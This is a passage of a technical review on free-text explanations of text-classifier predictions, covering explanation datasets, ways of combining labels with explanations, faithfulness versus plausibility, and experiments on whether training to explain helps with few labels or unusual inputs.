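# Free-Text Explanations of Classifier Predictions: Do They Help Models Generalise from Few Labels, and Are They Faithful?

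## What is a free-text explanation of a prediction, and what could it check?

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". A free-text explanation is a sentence or two of ordinary language that states why an input received its label. Much of the research on such explanations uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, gives an example with the premise "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis "A white race dog runs around his yard". The label is contradiction, and a paid annotator explained, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

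That explanation supplies a fact about race tracks which neither sentence contains. A highlight, the other common kind of explanation, cannot do this. It is a set of words in the input that someone marks as evidence for the label. Marking "track" and "yard" sends a reader to the right place, but the reader still has to make the connection. For some labels no marking works at all: Wiegreffe and Marasović mention comments with the label "no personal attack", where the evidence is the absence of abuse, and nobody can highlight an absence. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue on similar grounds that tasks which turn on unstated knowledge need free text. (Many papers call both kinds "rationales".)

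### Where the explanations come from

Most models that explain their predictions learned to do so from explanations that people wrote. The largest collection of these is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds explanations to all of SNLI, the Stanford NLI dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. According to *NILE* (2020), a paper on explaining NLI predictions, SNLI's premises came from image captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each label. For *e-SNLI*, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They first highlighted the words they thought essential, under rules that differed by label (for a neutral pair they could mark only the hypothesis), and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words. They were asked to write sentences that make sense alone,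 so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

Each training pair in e-SNLI has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three. About 11% of the first batch matched empty templates such as "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and workers rewrote those. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and estimated a final error rate of 9.62%. The rate for entailment was 19.55%, partly because workers often gave only one reason when the pair needed several.

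Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One version of their dataset, CoS-E, covers 8,560 questions with three answer choices, and the other covers 10,962 with five. Workers saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, and responded to the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the correct answer, not a model's prediction.

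Each CoS-E question has an explanation from only one worker, written under looser rules than in e-SNLI, and the quality suffered. Wiegreffe and Marasović found "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] given as the explanation for 529 different questions. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) quotes an item that asks what one fills with ink to print. The answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications".

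In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (2021), Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues worked with a private annotation firm to collect new explanations for 10,962 questions from the same source. For each question in their dataset, ECQA, annotators wrote facts that support the correct answer, facts that rule out the wrong ones, and a paragraph that combines the two. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air". The ECQA paragraph describes a disc made for skimming through the air, and adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time but ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play. ECQA paragraphs average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for CoS-E explanations.

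All three datasets share a limitation: their explanations say why the correct label is correct, and the annotators wrote them without seeing any model's output. Aggarwal and colleagues say they aimed to explain the correct answer without regard to any model. A model trained on this data therefore learns to write what a person would say to defend the right label. When it later predicts a wrong label, it has to justify that label without having seen justifications for wrong labels in training. The system of Camburu and colleagues has this mismatch by design, because its explanation generator receives the correct label during training and the predicted label afterwards.

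### Five ways to combine a label and an explanation

Write *x* for the input, *y* for the label and *e* for the explanation.

| Arrangement | Input → output | Can this explanation influence this label? |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | x → y | No explanation exists |
| Self-rationalising, label-first | x → (y, e) | No |
| Self-rationalising, explanation-first | x → (e, y) | Yes, though the model also has x |
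| Pipeline without the input | x → e, then e → y | Yes, and x reaches the label only through e |
| Pipeline with the input | x → e, then (x, e) → y | Yes, though the second model also has x |

The label-only model is the baseline for any claim that explanations improve a classifier. A self-rationalising model outputs both the label and the explanation, while a pipeline uses two models in sequence. Researchers can produce any of these formats by fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights on examples, or by in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The example explanations may come from people or from a larger model. Training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" is called distillation.

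The order matters because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens before it. For a label-first model the probability of the whole output factors as

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y).

The first factor does not contain *e*, since the model writes the label before the explanation. Narang and colleagues built their system, WT5, this way. They put the word "explain" before a film review and trained the model to output "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They warned that such a model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation, and Wiegreffe and colleagues quote this warning in full.

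Label-first explanations can still affect labels by another route, which is training. Camburu and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of two errors,

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation,

and chose α = 0.6. The explanation term changes weights that the label also depends on, so a model that practised explaining may label later inputs differently. But the particular sentence a reader sees under a particular prediction had no part in producing it.

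An explanation-first model has the factorisation p(e | x) · p(y | x, e). The explanation *e* can influence the label *y* but need not, because the model still receives the input *x* and can predict the label from *x* alone. The same is true of a pipeline whose second model also receives the input. In Rajani and colleagues' pipeline, for example, one language model writes an explanation, and a second model receives it together with the question and the choices.

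Only the pipeline that withholds *x* rules this out. Researchers sometimes call it "faithful by construction", but that name overstates what it guarantees. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the design needs explanations that suffice on their own, and many do not. For example, a CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". The second model must choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues fed human-written explanations to a model of this kind, then added the question back. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on the first version of CoS-E and by 12.2 on the second, but by only one point on e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations.

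Another weakness is label leakage, where the wording of an explanation reveals the label without giving a reason for it. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on e-SNLI explanations alone, with both sentences removed, and it recovered the label 96.83% of the time. This accuracy could reflect good explanations, but they also note that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entends "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". If the same reason can support two labels, the classifier must often use something else to distinguish them. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that e-SNLI explanations largely follow 28 templates, each tied to one label, so a pipeline can predict the label from the template. Even without leakage, the first model must in effect choose a label before it can explain it, and nothing in the design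 shows why it chose that label.

An explanation-first model resembles a model that writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that current language models often produce before an answer, but the two kinds of text serve different purposes. A short explanation explains why an input has its label, usually in one to three sentences. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) set that limit when choosing datasets for *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*. A chain of thought works through a problem, may run to pages with false starts, and can be the only way the model reaches the answer, as in long arithmetic. Evidence about one does not carry over to the other, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, treats the methods for testing highlights, free-text explanations and chains of thought separately.

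### Plausibility and faithfulness

Whatever the arrangement, a reader can ask whether an explanation is plausible and whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the now standard definitions: plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right.

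*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) includes a pair with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and the label entailment. Suppose a model gets this right only because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If it then writes "the judge was paid by the actor means that the actor paid the judge", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Writing "all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise" would be faithful, but no reader would accept it as a reason, since swapping "judge" and "actor" in the premise reverses its meaning without changing which words it contains. That explanation is therefore implausible.

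Models do take such shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a feature that goes with a label in the training data without being a reason for it, and SNLI is full of them: Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the words "sleeping" and "cat" both go with contradiction there. McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, to catch shortcuts based on overlap between the sentences. It targets three:

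- The model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- The model assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The model assumes that a premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

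For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per shortcut. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment. A model that relies on a shortcut should do very well on the first half and fail almost completely on the second, and the models they tested mostly did. HANS contains no explanations, but it exposes the reason behind a prediction from the labels alone, so it is useful later as a check on models' explanations of their own predictions.

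Jacovi and Goldberg worry that people confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously bad one. They also argue that human ratings of explanations can never measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model decided would not need the explanation. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. The 2026 thesis calls faithfulness an open validation problem, with proxy tests whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

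### Two hopes

Researchers have hoped for two benefits from explanations, both stated by Ross and colleagues. One is a better learning signal than labels provide. A label with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and it does not identify which part of the input mattered. An explanation does, so it might help a model learn from fewer examples or perform better on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or follow a different pattern than the training data. Models also have more difficulty using shortcuts to produce correct explanations than correct labels. When Camburu and colleagues gave a model the hypothesis without the premise, it got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

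The other hope is that the explanation lets a person check the prediction. Faithfulness hardly matters for checking whether the label is right. Someone who reads that race tracks are not usually in yards can judge that claim from common knowledge, whether or not the model used it. But faithfulness is essential for checking whether the model had a good reason. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that told texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by relying on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". A faithful explanation would have revealed this, while a merely plausible one would have been about religion.

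Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a limit of the first kind of check with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's predictions. So proving that explanations help users would not prove that they are faithful.

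Explanations could help a model learn without helping a reader check its predictions, or the reverse. In one experiment, Rajani and colleagues supplied explanations during training and removed them at test time. Accuracy rose by about two points, but the model gave readers no explanations to check. The label-first model of Camburu and colleagues explained every prediction but was no more accurate than the label-only model. That result does not show whether its explanations were true.

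## Does training to explain help when labels are scarce?

The experiments below compare the accuracy of models that learned from explanations and models that learned only from labels, or make a similar comparison, on test data from the same source as the training data. The earliest experiments used every available label, so they can only show whether explanations help when labels are plentiful.

### Early results with every label

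Camburu and colleagues found no gain on e-SNLI. Over five runs, their label-only model averaged 84.01% accuracy and the same model trained with explanations averaged 83.96%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the tie, because they tried nine weightings of label error against explanation error and four sizes for the part of the network that writes the explanation, then kept the settings with the best validation accuracy.

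Their pipeline without the input did worse, reaching 81.59%, or 81.71% with an attention mechanism, which lets the model look back at particular words as it writes. But its explanations were better. In a sample that Camburu and colleagues graded by hand, about 64% of explanations from the pipeline with attention were correct, compared with about 35% from the label-first model.

One of their results was more encouraging. They froze the part of each model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, then trained small classifiers on top of it for ten other tasks. This is a common way to cope with scarce labels, because most of the network needs no further training. The version that had learned to explain did significantly better than the label-only version on four tasks and significantly worse on one. As a control, they trained another version to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead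 of writing an explanation. It did significantly worse than the label-only version on six tasks and better on two, so extra practice at writing text does not account for the gains. The gains are small, though. On an opinion-polarity task, for example, accuracy rose from 88.46% to 88.78%.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) reported in *Explain Yourself!* that explanations raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA. With labels alone, BERT, a pretrained network that people fine-tune for classification, answered 63.8% of the three-choice development questions correctly. Adding human explanations during training but not testing raised this to 65.5%, or about 16 more correct answers out of 950. Accuracy reached 72.6% when GPT, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations and BERT received them in both training and testing.

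The pipeline's larger gain disappeared on the harder, five-choice version, where it scored 55.7% on the test set, below the label-only model's 56.7%. The model that saw human explanations only during training scored 58.2%, so the smaller gain remained. Rajani and colleagues noticed that many of the pipeline's wrong answers came with explanations that named the right one. For a question about where to keep spare linens near one's socks, GPT wrote "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT still did not choose "dresser drawers". The pipeline also used two pretrained models and the baseline only one, so some of the 8.8-point gain on the easier version may have come from general knowledge GPT learned in pretraining.

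When BERT could also read the human explanations at test time, its accuracy rose to 89.8%. But the annotators had seen the correct answers, so this figure measures how much a well-informed hint helps, not the accuracy a classifier could reach on new questions.

WT5 does not show whether training to explain helps, because Narang and colleagues did not report a label-only version of the same model on e-SNLI or CoS-E. Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.3% on e-SNLI and 82.7% on CoS-E, against previous bests of 91.6% and 83.7%, but those earlier scores came from other systems. Their closest approach to a controlled comparison was on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, where T5, the pretrained model underlying WT5, scored 87.6 without explanations and 86.6 with them. Those explanations were highlights rather than free text.

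In another, more informative experiment, they kept every label in the training data but only 100 of the explanations. Accuracy stayed roughly constant on both e-SNLI and CoS-E, even though this meant discarding more than 99.9% of the explanations for e-SNLI. If those explanations had been helping the model choose labels, accuracy should have dropped.

### Distilling Step-by-Step

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) reported far larger benefits, measured in labels saved. Their explanations came from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. For each task, they gave PaLM about ten examples with explanations, and it then wrote an explanation and a label for every training input.

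The student was a T5 with 220 million parameters. It saw each input under two prefixes. After the prefix for labels it had to output the label, and after the prefix for explanations it had to output PaLM's explanation. Training minimised

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale,

where each term is the average error on one of the two outputs and λ sets how much the explanations count. At test time the user supplies only the label prefix, so the student is as fast as a label-only model and needs no help from PaLM. The explanations can affect a prediction only through the weights, as in Camburu and colleagues' label-first model. If a user does ask for an explanation, the student writes it from the input alone and not from the label it predicted, so nothing in the design makes the two agree.

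In one set of experiments the student learned from human labels and PaLM's explanations. Hsieh and colleagues found that it beat a label-only T5 at every training-set size they tried. They also looked for the smallest share of the data with which it could beat a label-only T5 trained on the whole set:

| Dataset | Full training set | Share needed | Examples needed | Label-only accuracy, full set | Accuracy with explanations, full set |
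|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 12.5% | about 68,700 | 88.38 | 89.51 |
| ANLI | 16,946 | 25% | about 4,240 | 43.58 | 49.58 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8,766 | 75% | about 6,570 | 62.19 | 63.29 |
| SVAMP | 720 | 80% | 576 | 62.63 | 65.50 |

ANLI is a harder NLI dataset. SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems, so its explanations are worked solutions, closer to chains of thought than to reasons for a label. The gain on SVAMP is about six problems, from a test set of only 200.

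The e-SNLI result is "low data" only in the sense that 68,700 labelled pairs is a small fraction of an enormous dataset. Few people with scarce labels have that many. The savings also shrink with dataset size, from 87.5% on the largest to 20% on the smallest. Four different tasks cannot establish a trend, but if explanations helped most when labels were few, we would expect the opposite pattern.

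A flat learning curve probably accounts for much of the saving in labels on e-SNLI. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, trained a T5 of the same size on e-SNLI labels alone. It reached 82.9% with 300 labels and 89.7% with the full set, a gain of less than seven points from roughly 1,800 times as many labels. When extra labels help this little, a method that adds one point can replace hundreds of thousands of them, and PaLM's explanations added about one point on the full set. The ANLI result is stronger because accuracy rose by six points and the student needed only about 4,240 examples to beat the label-only model.

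Hsieh and colleagues do report one result with a few hundred labels. When trained on 0.1% of e-SNLI, about 550 examples, the student outperformed PaLM, which was prompted but not fine-tuned. They say that a T5 trained only on labels needed more data to outperform PaLM. This suggests that the advantage of training on explanations extends to small training sets, at least on e-SNLI.

### The explanation or the teacher?

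The student in these experiments has two advantages over the label-only model. It is trained to explain, and it learns from text written by a model more than 2,000 times its size. That text can contain knowledge that a model would learn only slowly from labels. In an example from Hsieh and colleagues, PaLM's explanation of a problem about carpeting a room includes the formula for area, which a small model might need many solved problems to learn.

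They also repeated the comparison without human labels, training both students on PaLM's labels and only one on its explanations as well. On e-SNLI, the student with explanations again needed only 12.5% of the inputs to beat the other student trained on all of them. On ANLI, its advantage averaged 13% across three student sizes, compared with 8% when the labels came from people. Access to PaLM's answers therefore cannot explain the whole gain. However, an explanation may transfer more information from PaLM than a one-word label does.

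To test how much the teacher mattered, Hsieh and colleagues replaced PaLM with GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The gain over the label-only model fell from 1.13 points to 0.74 on e-SNLI, from 6.00 to 4.57 on ANLI and from 2.87 to 0.37 on SVAMP. On CommonsenseQA it barely changed, from 1.10 to 1.06. These drops suggest that the gain depends partly on the teacher, not only on practice at explaining. Still, most of the gain on the three datasets other than SVAMP remained with a teacher 27 times smaller.

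The way the student uses the explanations matters at least as much. Hsieh and colleagues trained another student to write PaLM's explanation and then the label, which makes it an explanation-first model. Its accuracy was 43.50% on ANLI and 61.37% on CommonsenseQA, slightly below the label-only model on both. On e-SNLI it kept less than half of the gain. This student learned from the same PaLM text, so the knowledge in that text was not enough to help. One likely reason is that an explanation-first model predicts its label after writing its own explanation, which is often poor when the model is small, whereas the student with two prefixes can predict the label without writing an explanation first.

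These comparisons leave it uncertain how much explaining itself contributes. Training the student on explanations from a model of its own size could isolate that contribution, because such a model would add little outside knowledge. Training it on the human explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E would show whether PaLM's explanations have a particular advantage. Camburu and colleagues gained nothing from human explanations, but their model was older, had no language-model pretraining and wrote its explanations after its labels, so their result does not show how the two-prefix student would have done with the same text.

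### A few hundred labels or fewer

Veerubhotla and colleagues gave their models only 100 labelled and explained examples per class. That makes 300 for e-SNLI, 500 for ECQA, and 200 for ComVE, a task in which the model picks which of two sentences makes no sense. They treated the rest of each training set as unlabelled text.

They used that text for self-training, in which a model labels new inputs and then learns from its own labels. Their method trains two teachers this way, both T5 models with 220 million parameters. One predicts the label from the input, and the other writes an explanation from the input and the label. After each round of labelling, a new copy of the teacher learns from the results, with more weight on outputs the previous copy was confident about. When both teachers stop improving, a single label-first student learns from their outputs and the original labelled examples.

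Veerubhotla and colleagues report an average accuracy of 69.3% for this student, compared with 63.5% for a label-first model trained only on the few labelled examples. But that baseline also explains its predictions. The comparison with label-only models, which they include as part of their analysis, looks quite different:

| Training data | Model | e-SNLI | ComVE | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | Label-only | 89.7 | 90.2 | 55.9 |
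| All labels | Label-first | 90.4 | 86.2 | 53.6 |
| 100 labels per class | Label-only | 82.9 | 75.7 | 39.7 |
| 100 labels per class | Label-first | 82.6 | 73.8 | 34.3 |
| 100 per class, plus unlabelled text | Label-only | 83.8 | 78.8 | 44.4 |
| 100 per class, plus unlabelled text | Label-first | 83.4 | 79.2 | 41.8 |
| 100 per class, plus unlabelled text | Student of two teachers | 84.0 | 79.6 | 44.3 |

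With 100 labels per class and no unlabelled text, learning to explain lowered accuracy on all three tasks, and by more than five points on ECQA. With all labels, it raised accuracy slightly on e-SNLI and lowered it on the other two. WT5 used the same kind of model but did not include this comparison.

The student of two teachers beats the self-trained label-only model by only 0.3 points on average, which is too little to count as a gain over three runs on each task. The student also gets its labels from that same label-only model, which never trains on explanations. Its improvement over the 63.5% baseline therefore comes almost entirely from unlabelled text. The method does produce a model that explains its predictions without losing accuracy, which the simpler label-first models mostly failed to do at this scale.

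The losses may occur because, when every token counts equally, most of the training goes into the explanation. A label in these datasets is about two tokens long and an explanation is 14 to 26, so the label makes up only 7% to 12% of what a label-first model learns to write. Veerubhotla and colleagues corrected for this in their final student model by weighting the label's share of the error at 0.8 or 0.9. Hsieh and colleagues got a similar effect by putting the label and the explanation in separate outputs and averaging the error within each.

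Veerubhotla and colleagues also varied the number of labels. On ECQA the student of two teachers scored 30.6% with 10 labelled examples per class, 44.3% with 100, 47.8% with 200 and 51.3% with 500. More labels helped, but they did not repeat this with a label-only model, so the figures don't show whether explanations matter more when labels are few. On e-SNLI the same student reached 82.0% with 30 labels in total. They suspect that T5's pretraining tasks overlap with e-SNLI, which probably explains part of this score. If a model has already learned NLI from other data, training it on 30 new labels doesn't test how well it learns from few labels, and ComVE is a better test. With 20 labels the student scored 49.6% on ComVE, which is no better than guessing.

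*ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used the benchmark that Marasović and colleagues built for models that explain from few examples. The benchmark covers e-SNLI, ComVE, ECQA and SBIC. In SBIC, the model decides whether a post is offensive. Each task has 60 separate splits, each with 48 labelled training examples and 350 test examples, so the results do not depend on a single sample.

ZARA is also a form of self-training, but it uses explanations to help decide which of the model's own labels to trust. A model trained on the 48 examples first writes a label and an explanation for each of 350 unlabelled inputs. Chen and colleagues then turn each output into an NLI problem. For example, if the model picks "I drove my computer to the gas station" as the sentence that makes no sense and explains, "you can't drive a computer", the explanation becomes the premise and the chosen sentence the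 hypothesis. Three existing NLI models score whether the two contradict each other, and if the average score is high enough, the example joins the training set. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the enlarged set.

Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons:

| Task | 200M parameters | 770M parameters | 2.7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 67.3 → 74.1 | 81.3 → 87.2 | 89.0 → 93.7 |
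| SBIC | 67.5 → 72.9 | 71.1 → 74.7 | 71.7 → 76.1 |
| e-SNLI | 75.0 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 86.0 | 87.4 → 89.5 |
| ECQA | 41.4 → 39.5 | 57.2 → 57.6 | 65.9 → 70.0 |

The filter depends on plausible explanations accompanying correct labels, and Chen and colleagues checked this with human judges. On ECQA, the model's answer was right 77.2% of the time when the judges found its explanation plausible and 47.6% of the time when they did not. On SBIC, the figures were 91.8% and 56.4%. The link was weaker on e-SNLI, where they were 93.8% and 88.9%. A plausible explanation also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. One question describes a man who missed a flight because he stayed too long in an object made for humans to relax in. The model answered "couch" and gave a sensible explanation, but the correct answer was "bed".

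The numbers before the arrows come from models that already generate explanations, so the gains are not evidence that explanations beat labels alone. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the filter picks more accurate examples than random selection, but they did not compare it with the obvious simpler alternative, a label-only model that keeps its most confident predictions.

ZARA also uses far more supervision than 48 examples. Its three NLI models were trained on MultiNLI, one of the largest NLI datasets, and e-SNLI is itself an NLI task, so they had already been trained on the task the small model is learning. The gains on ComVE and SBIC are more persuasive because those tasks are only related to NLI.

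### One explanation or several more labels?

None of these experiments compares spending a fixed budget on explanations with spending it on more labels. Veerubhotla and colleagues call explanations laborious and costly to collect, and Hsieh and colleagues call human-written ones expensive, but neither group measures the cost. Studies from 2025 and 2026 may have made this comparison, or compared training on explanations with a label-only model at different numbers of labels, but the literature from those years has not been checked for either.

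The savings reported by Hsieh and colleagues do allow a rough calculation. Suppose an explanation costs *k* times as much as a label. Then *n* explained examples cost as much as *n*(1 + *k*) plain labels, and explanations are worth buying only if

accuracy(*n* explained examples) > accuracy(*n*(1 + *k*) plain labels).

If training with explanations on a share *s* of the dataset works as well as training on the whole dataset without them, the two options cost the same when each explanation costs *k* = 1/*s* − 1 times as much as a label. On e-SNLI, where *s* is 12.5%, using explanations is cheaper as long as each costs less than seven labels. The limit is three labels on ANLI, but only a third of a label on CommonsenseQA and a quarter of a label on SVAMP.

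It seems feasible to write an explanation for less than seven times the cost of a label, but not for a third of the cost of picking an answer, so on CommonsenseQA the money would be better spent on labels. This assumes that human explanations teach a student model as much as PaLM's do, which is doubtful for e-SNLI, since Camburu and colleagues gained no accuracy from more than half a million human explanations.

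When a large model writes the explanations, people need to annotate only about ten examples per task, and the main expense is running the model on every training input. This makes explanations more worthwhile, but only for tasks that the large model can already explain reasonably well. Using unlabelled text may be cheaper still. In Veerubhotla and colleagues' experiments, self-training raised the label-only model's average accuracy from 66.1% to 69.0% without further annotation, while adding human explanations to the same few hundred labels lowered it to 63.5%.

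## Does it help on inputs unlike the training data?

A shortcut that works in training usually works on test data from the same source, so the scores above do not show whether the models learned the task. If explanations teach a model the real reasons for a label, they should help most on inputs where the shortcut fails.

Word overlap illustrates the argument. Ross and colleagues searched SNLI's training data for features that occur with one label more often than chance would allow, and found 3,496. The evidence was strongest for high overlap, where the premise contains at least 80% of the hypothesis's words and the label tends to be entailment. Suppose the premise is "A man in a red hat is playing guitar", the hypothesis is "A man is playing guitar" and the label is entailment. From the label alone, a model could conclude either that shared words mean entailment or that a sentence stays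 true when it loses a description. The explanation "a man in a red hat is still a man" fits only the rule about descriptions, and to write it the model must work out which words describe the man. A model that used this knowledge to choose labels should not conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced.

Nothing forces the model to use the knowledge this way, though, especially if it writes the label first.

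### Unseen words and unseen sentence patterns

Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested this on HANS, a dataset McCoy and colleagues built to catch overlap shortcuts. They wrote an explanation template for each of the 118 templates that generate HANS's 30 kinds of sentence pair, and called the result e-HANS. For the premise "the scientists that talked thanked the psychotherapists" and the hypothesis "the scientists thanked the psychotherapists", the explanation is "the scientists that talked are still the scientists". When the psychologists' running is only a condition in the premise, the explanation ends with "we do not know whether the psychologists ran".

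They divided the templates at random into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated the groups. They drew 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples from each training template, so the training sets ranged from about 94 pairs to about 1,500. They also added new words to the HANS vocabulary and kept some out of training. This gave four test conditions, one for each combination of seen or unseen words with seen or unseen templates.

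The explanation model was a pipeline with the input, built from two BERT networks. The label-only model, a single BERT classifier, outperformed it in all four conditions at every training size. Training both models on e-SNLI first improved their accuracy on unseen words and templates, but the label-only model still did better.

The explanations did well on the usual automatic measure, BLEU, which scores a text from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference text. With 16 examples per template, they scored above 90 on seen words and seen templates, and above 60 on seen words and unseen templates. But shared wording is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right, and Zhou and Tan found two serious faults that the BLEU scores did not reflect.

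The explanations often mentioned people or places that appeared in neither sentence. With unseen words, 99% of plain BERT's explanations did this, as did about 60% of those from the version first trained on e-SNLI. With seen words, the rate was above 50% at four examples per template but close to zero at 16. These figures are conservative because Zhou and Tan counted only invented professions and locations. In one case, the premise was that the chaplains near the singer needed the author. The model's explanation began "the psychologists are in front of the musician" and ended "we do not know whether the illustrators helped the writer".

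The other problem was that the generated explanations often left out the phrase "we do not know" where it belonged. The phrase is a strong clue for the classifier because it occurs in the true explanations only when the label is non-entailment. Unseen templates caused more omissions than unseen words. Zhou and Tan report that the phrase never appeared where it did not belong, but the explanation about the chaplains includes it even though the premise entails that the chaplains needed the author.

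Accuracy rose dramatically when Zhou and Tan supplied the true explanations at test time, so the classifier could use good explanations, and the failure lay mainly in the network that wrote the explanations. But some of that rise may have come from the phrase "we do not know", which reveals the label by itself. The experiment tests whether explanations help a model apply what it learned from some constructions to others, and with a network this weak at writing explanations, they did not. This differs slightly from testing resistance to a shortcut. HANS pairs have high word overlap under both labels, so a model trained on them has no reason to treat overlap as a sign of entailment.

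### Shortcuts already in the data

Ross and colleagues trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, in which overlap predicts the label, and tested on pairs where it does not. They used two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. Standard T5 had already been trained on SNLI labels, so they chose a version with further training on plain text. They compared label-only models with label-first models over five runs at each training-set size: 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples. The label-first models saw every example twice, once with the label alone and once with the explanation added.

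Besides HANS, they tested on CAD, a set of examples that people edited so that the correct label changed. They also tested on subsets of the SNLI test set. One contains pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. Another, the "hard" subset, contains 333 pairs whose telltale features all point to a wrong label. The "easy" subset contains 76 pairs whose features point to the right one. A large gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs suggests that a model relies on those features.

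With 1,000 training examples, explanations helped most of the models a little. The table gives the accuracy of the label-only model and, in brackets, the change when the model learned to explain.

| Model | SNLI test set | CAD | HANS | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.37 (+0.21) | 57.85 (+1.04) | 51.30 (+0.96) | 56.86 (+1.41) |
| BART-large | 84.62 (+1.05) | 71.20 (+1.75) | 50.18 (+0.44) | 73.82 (+2.04) |
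| GPT-2-medium | 66.39 (+1.12) | 48.84 (+0.80) | 52.66 (+1.42) | 47.59 (+3.61) |
| T5-large | 84.03 (+0.26) | 71.08 (+0.62) | 51.54 (−1.13) | 75.45 (−0.42) |

Some of these gains are uncertain. For example, GPT-2-medium's 3.61-point gain on the hard subset has a standard error of 2.16. The gains on HANS, which matter most for the argument about overlap, are tiny. Guessing scores 50% on HANS, and no model in the table exceeded about 54% with explanations. Training on a thousand explanations barely affected these models' use of the shortcut with the strongest evidence in their training data.

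With more data, the effect tended to reverse. In the larger training sets, learning to explain made every model except BART-large worse on at least some measures, mainly accuracy on the hard subset (the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong) and the gap between easy and hard pairs. BART-base also lost accuracy on HANS. T5 did not fit the pattern. Learning to explain lowered both T5 models' HANS accuracy at every training size, yet it narrowed T5-large's gap between easy and hard pairs from 5,000 examples upwards. Ross and colleagues suspect that T5's pretraining is responsible but could not say how.

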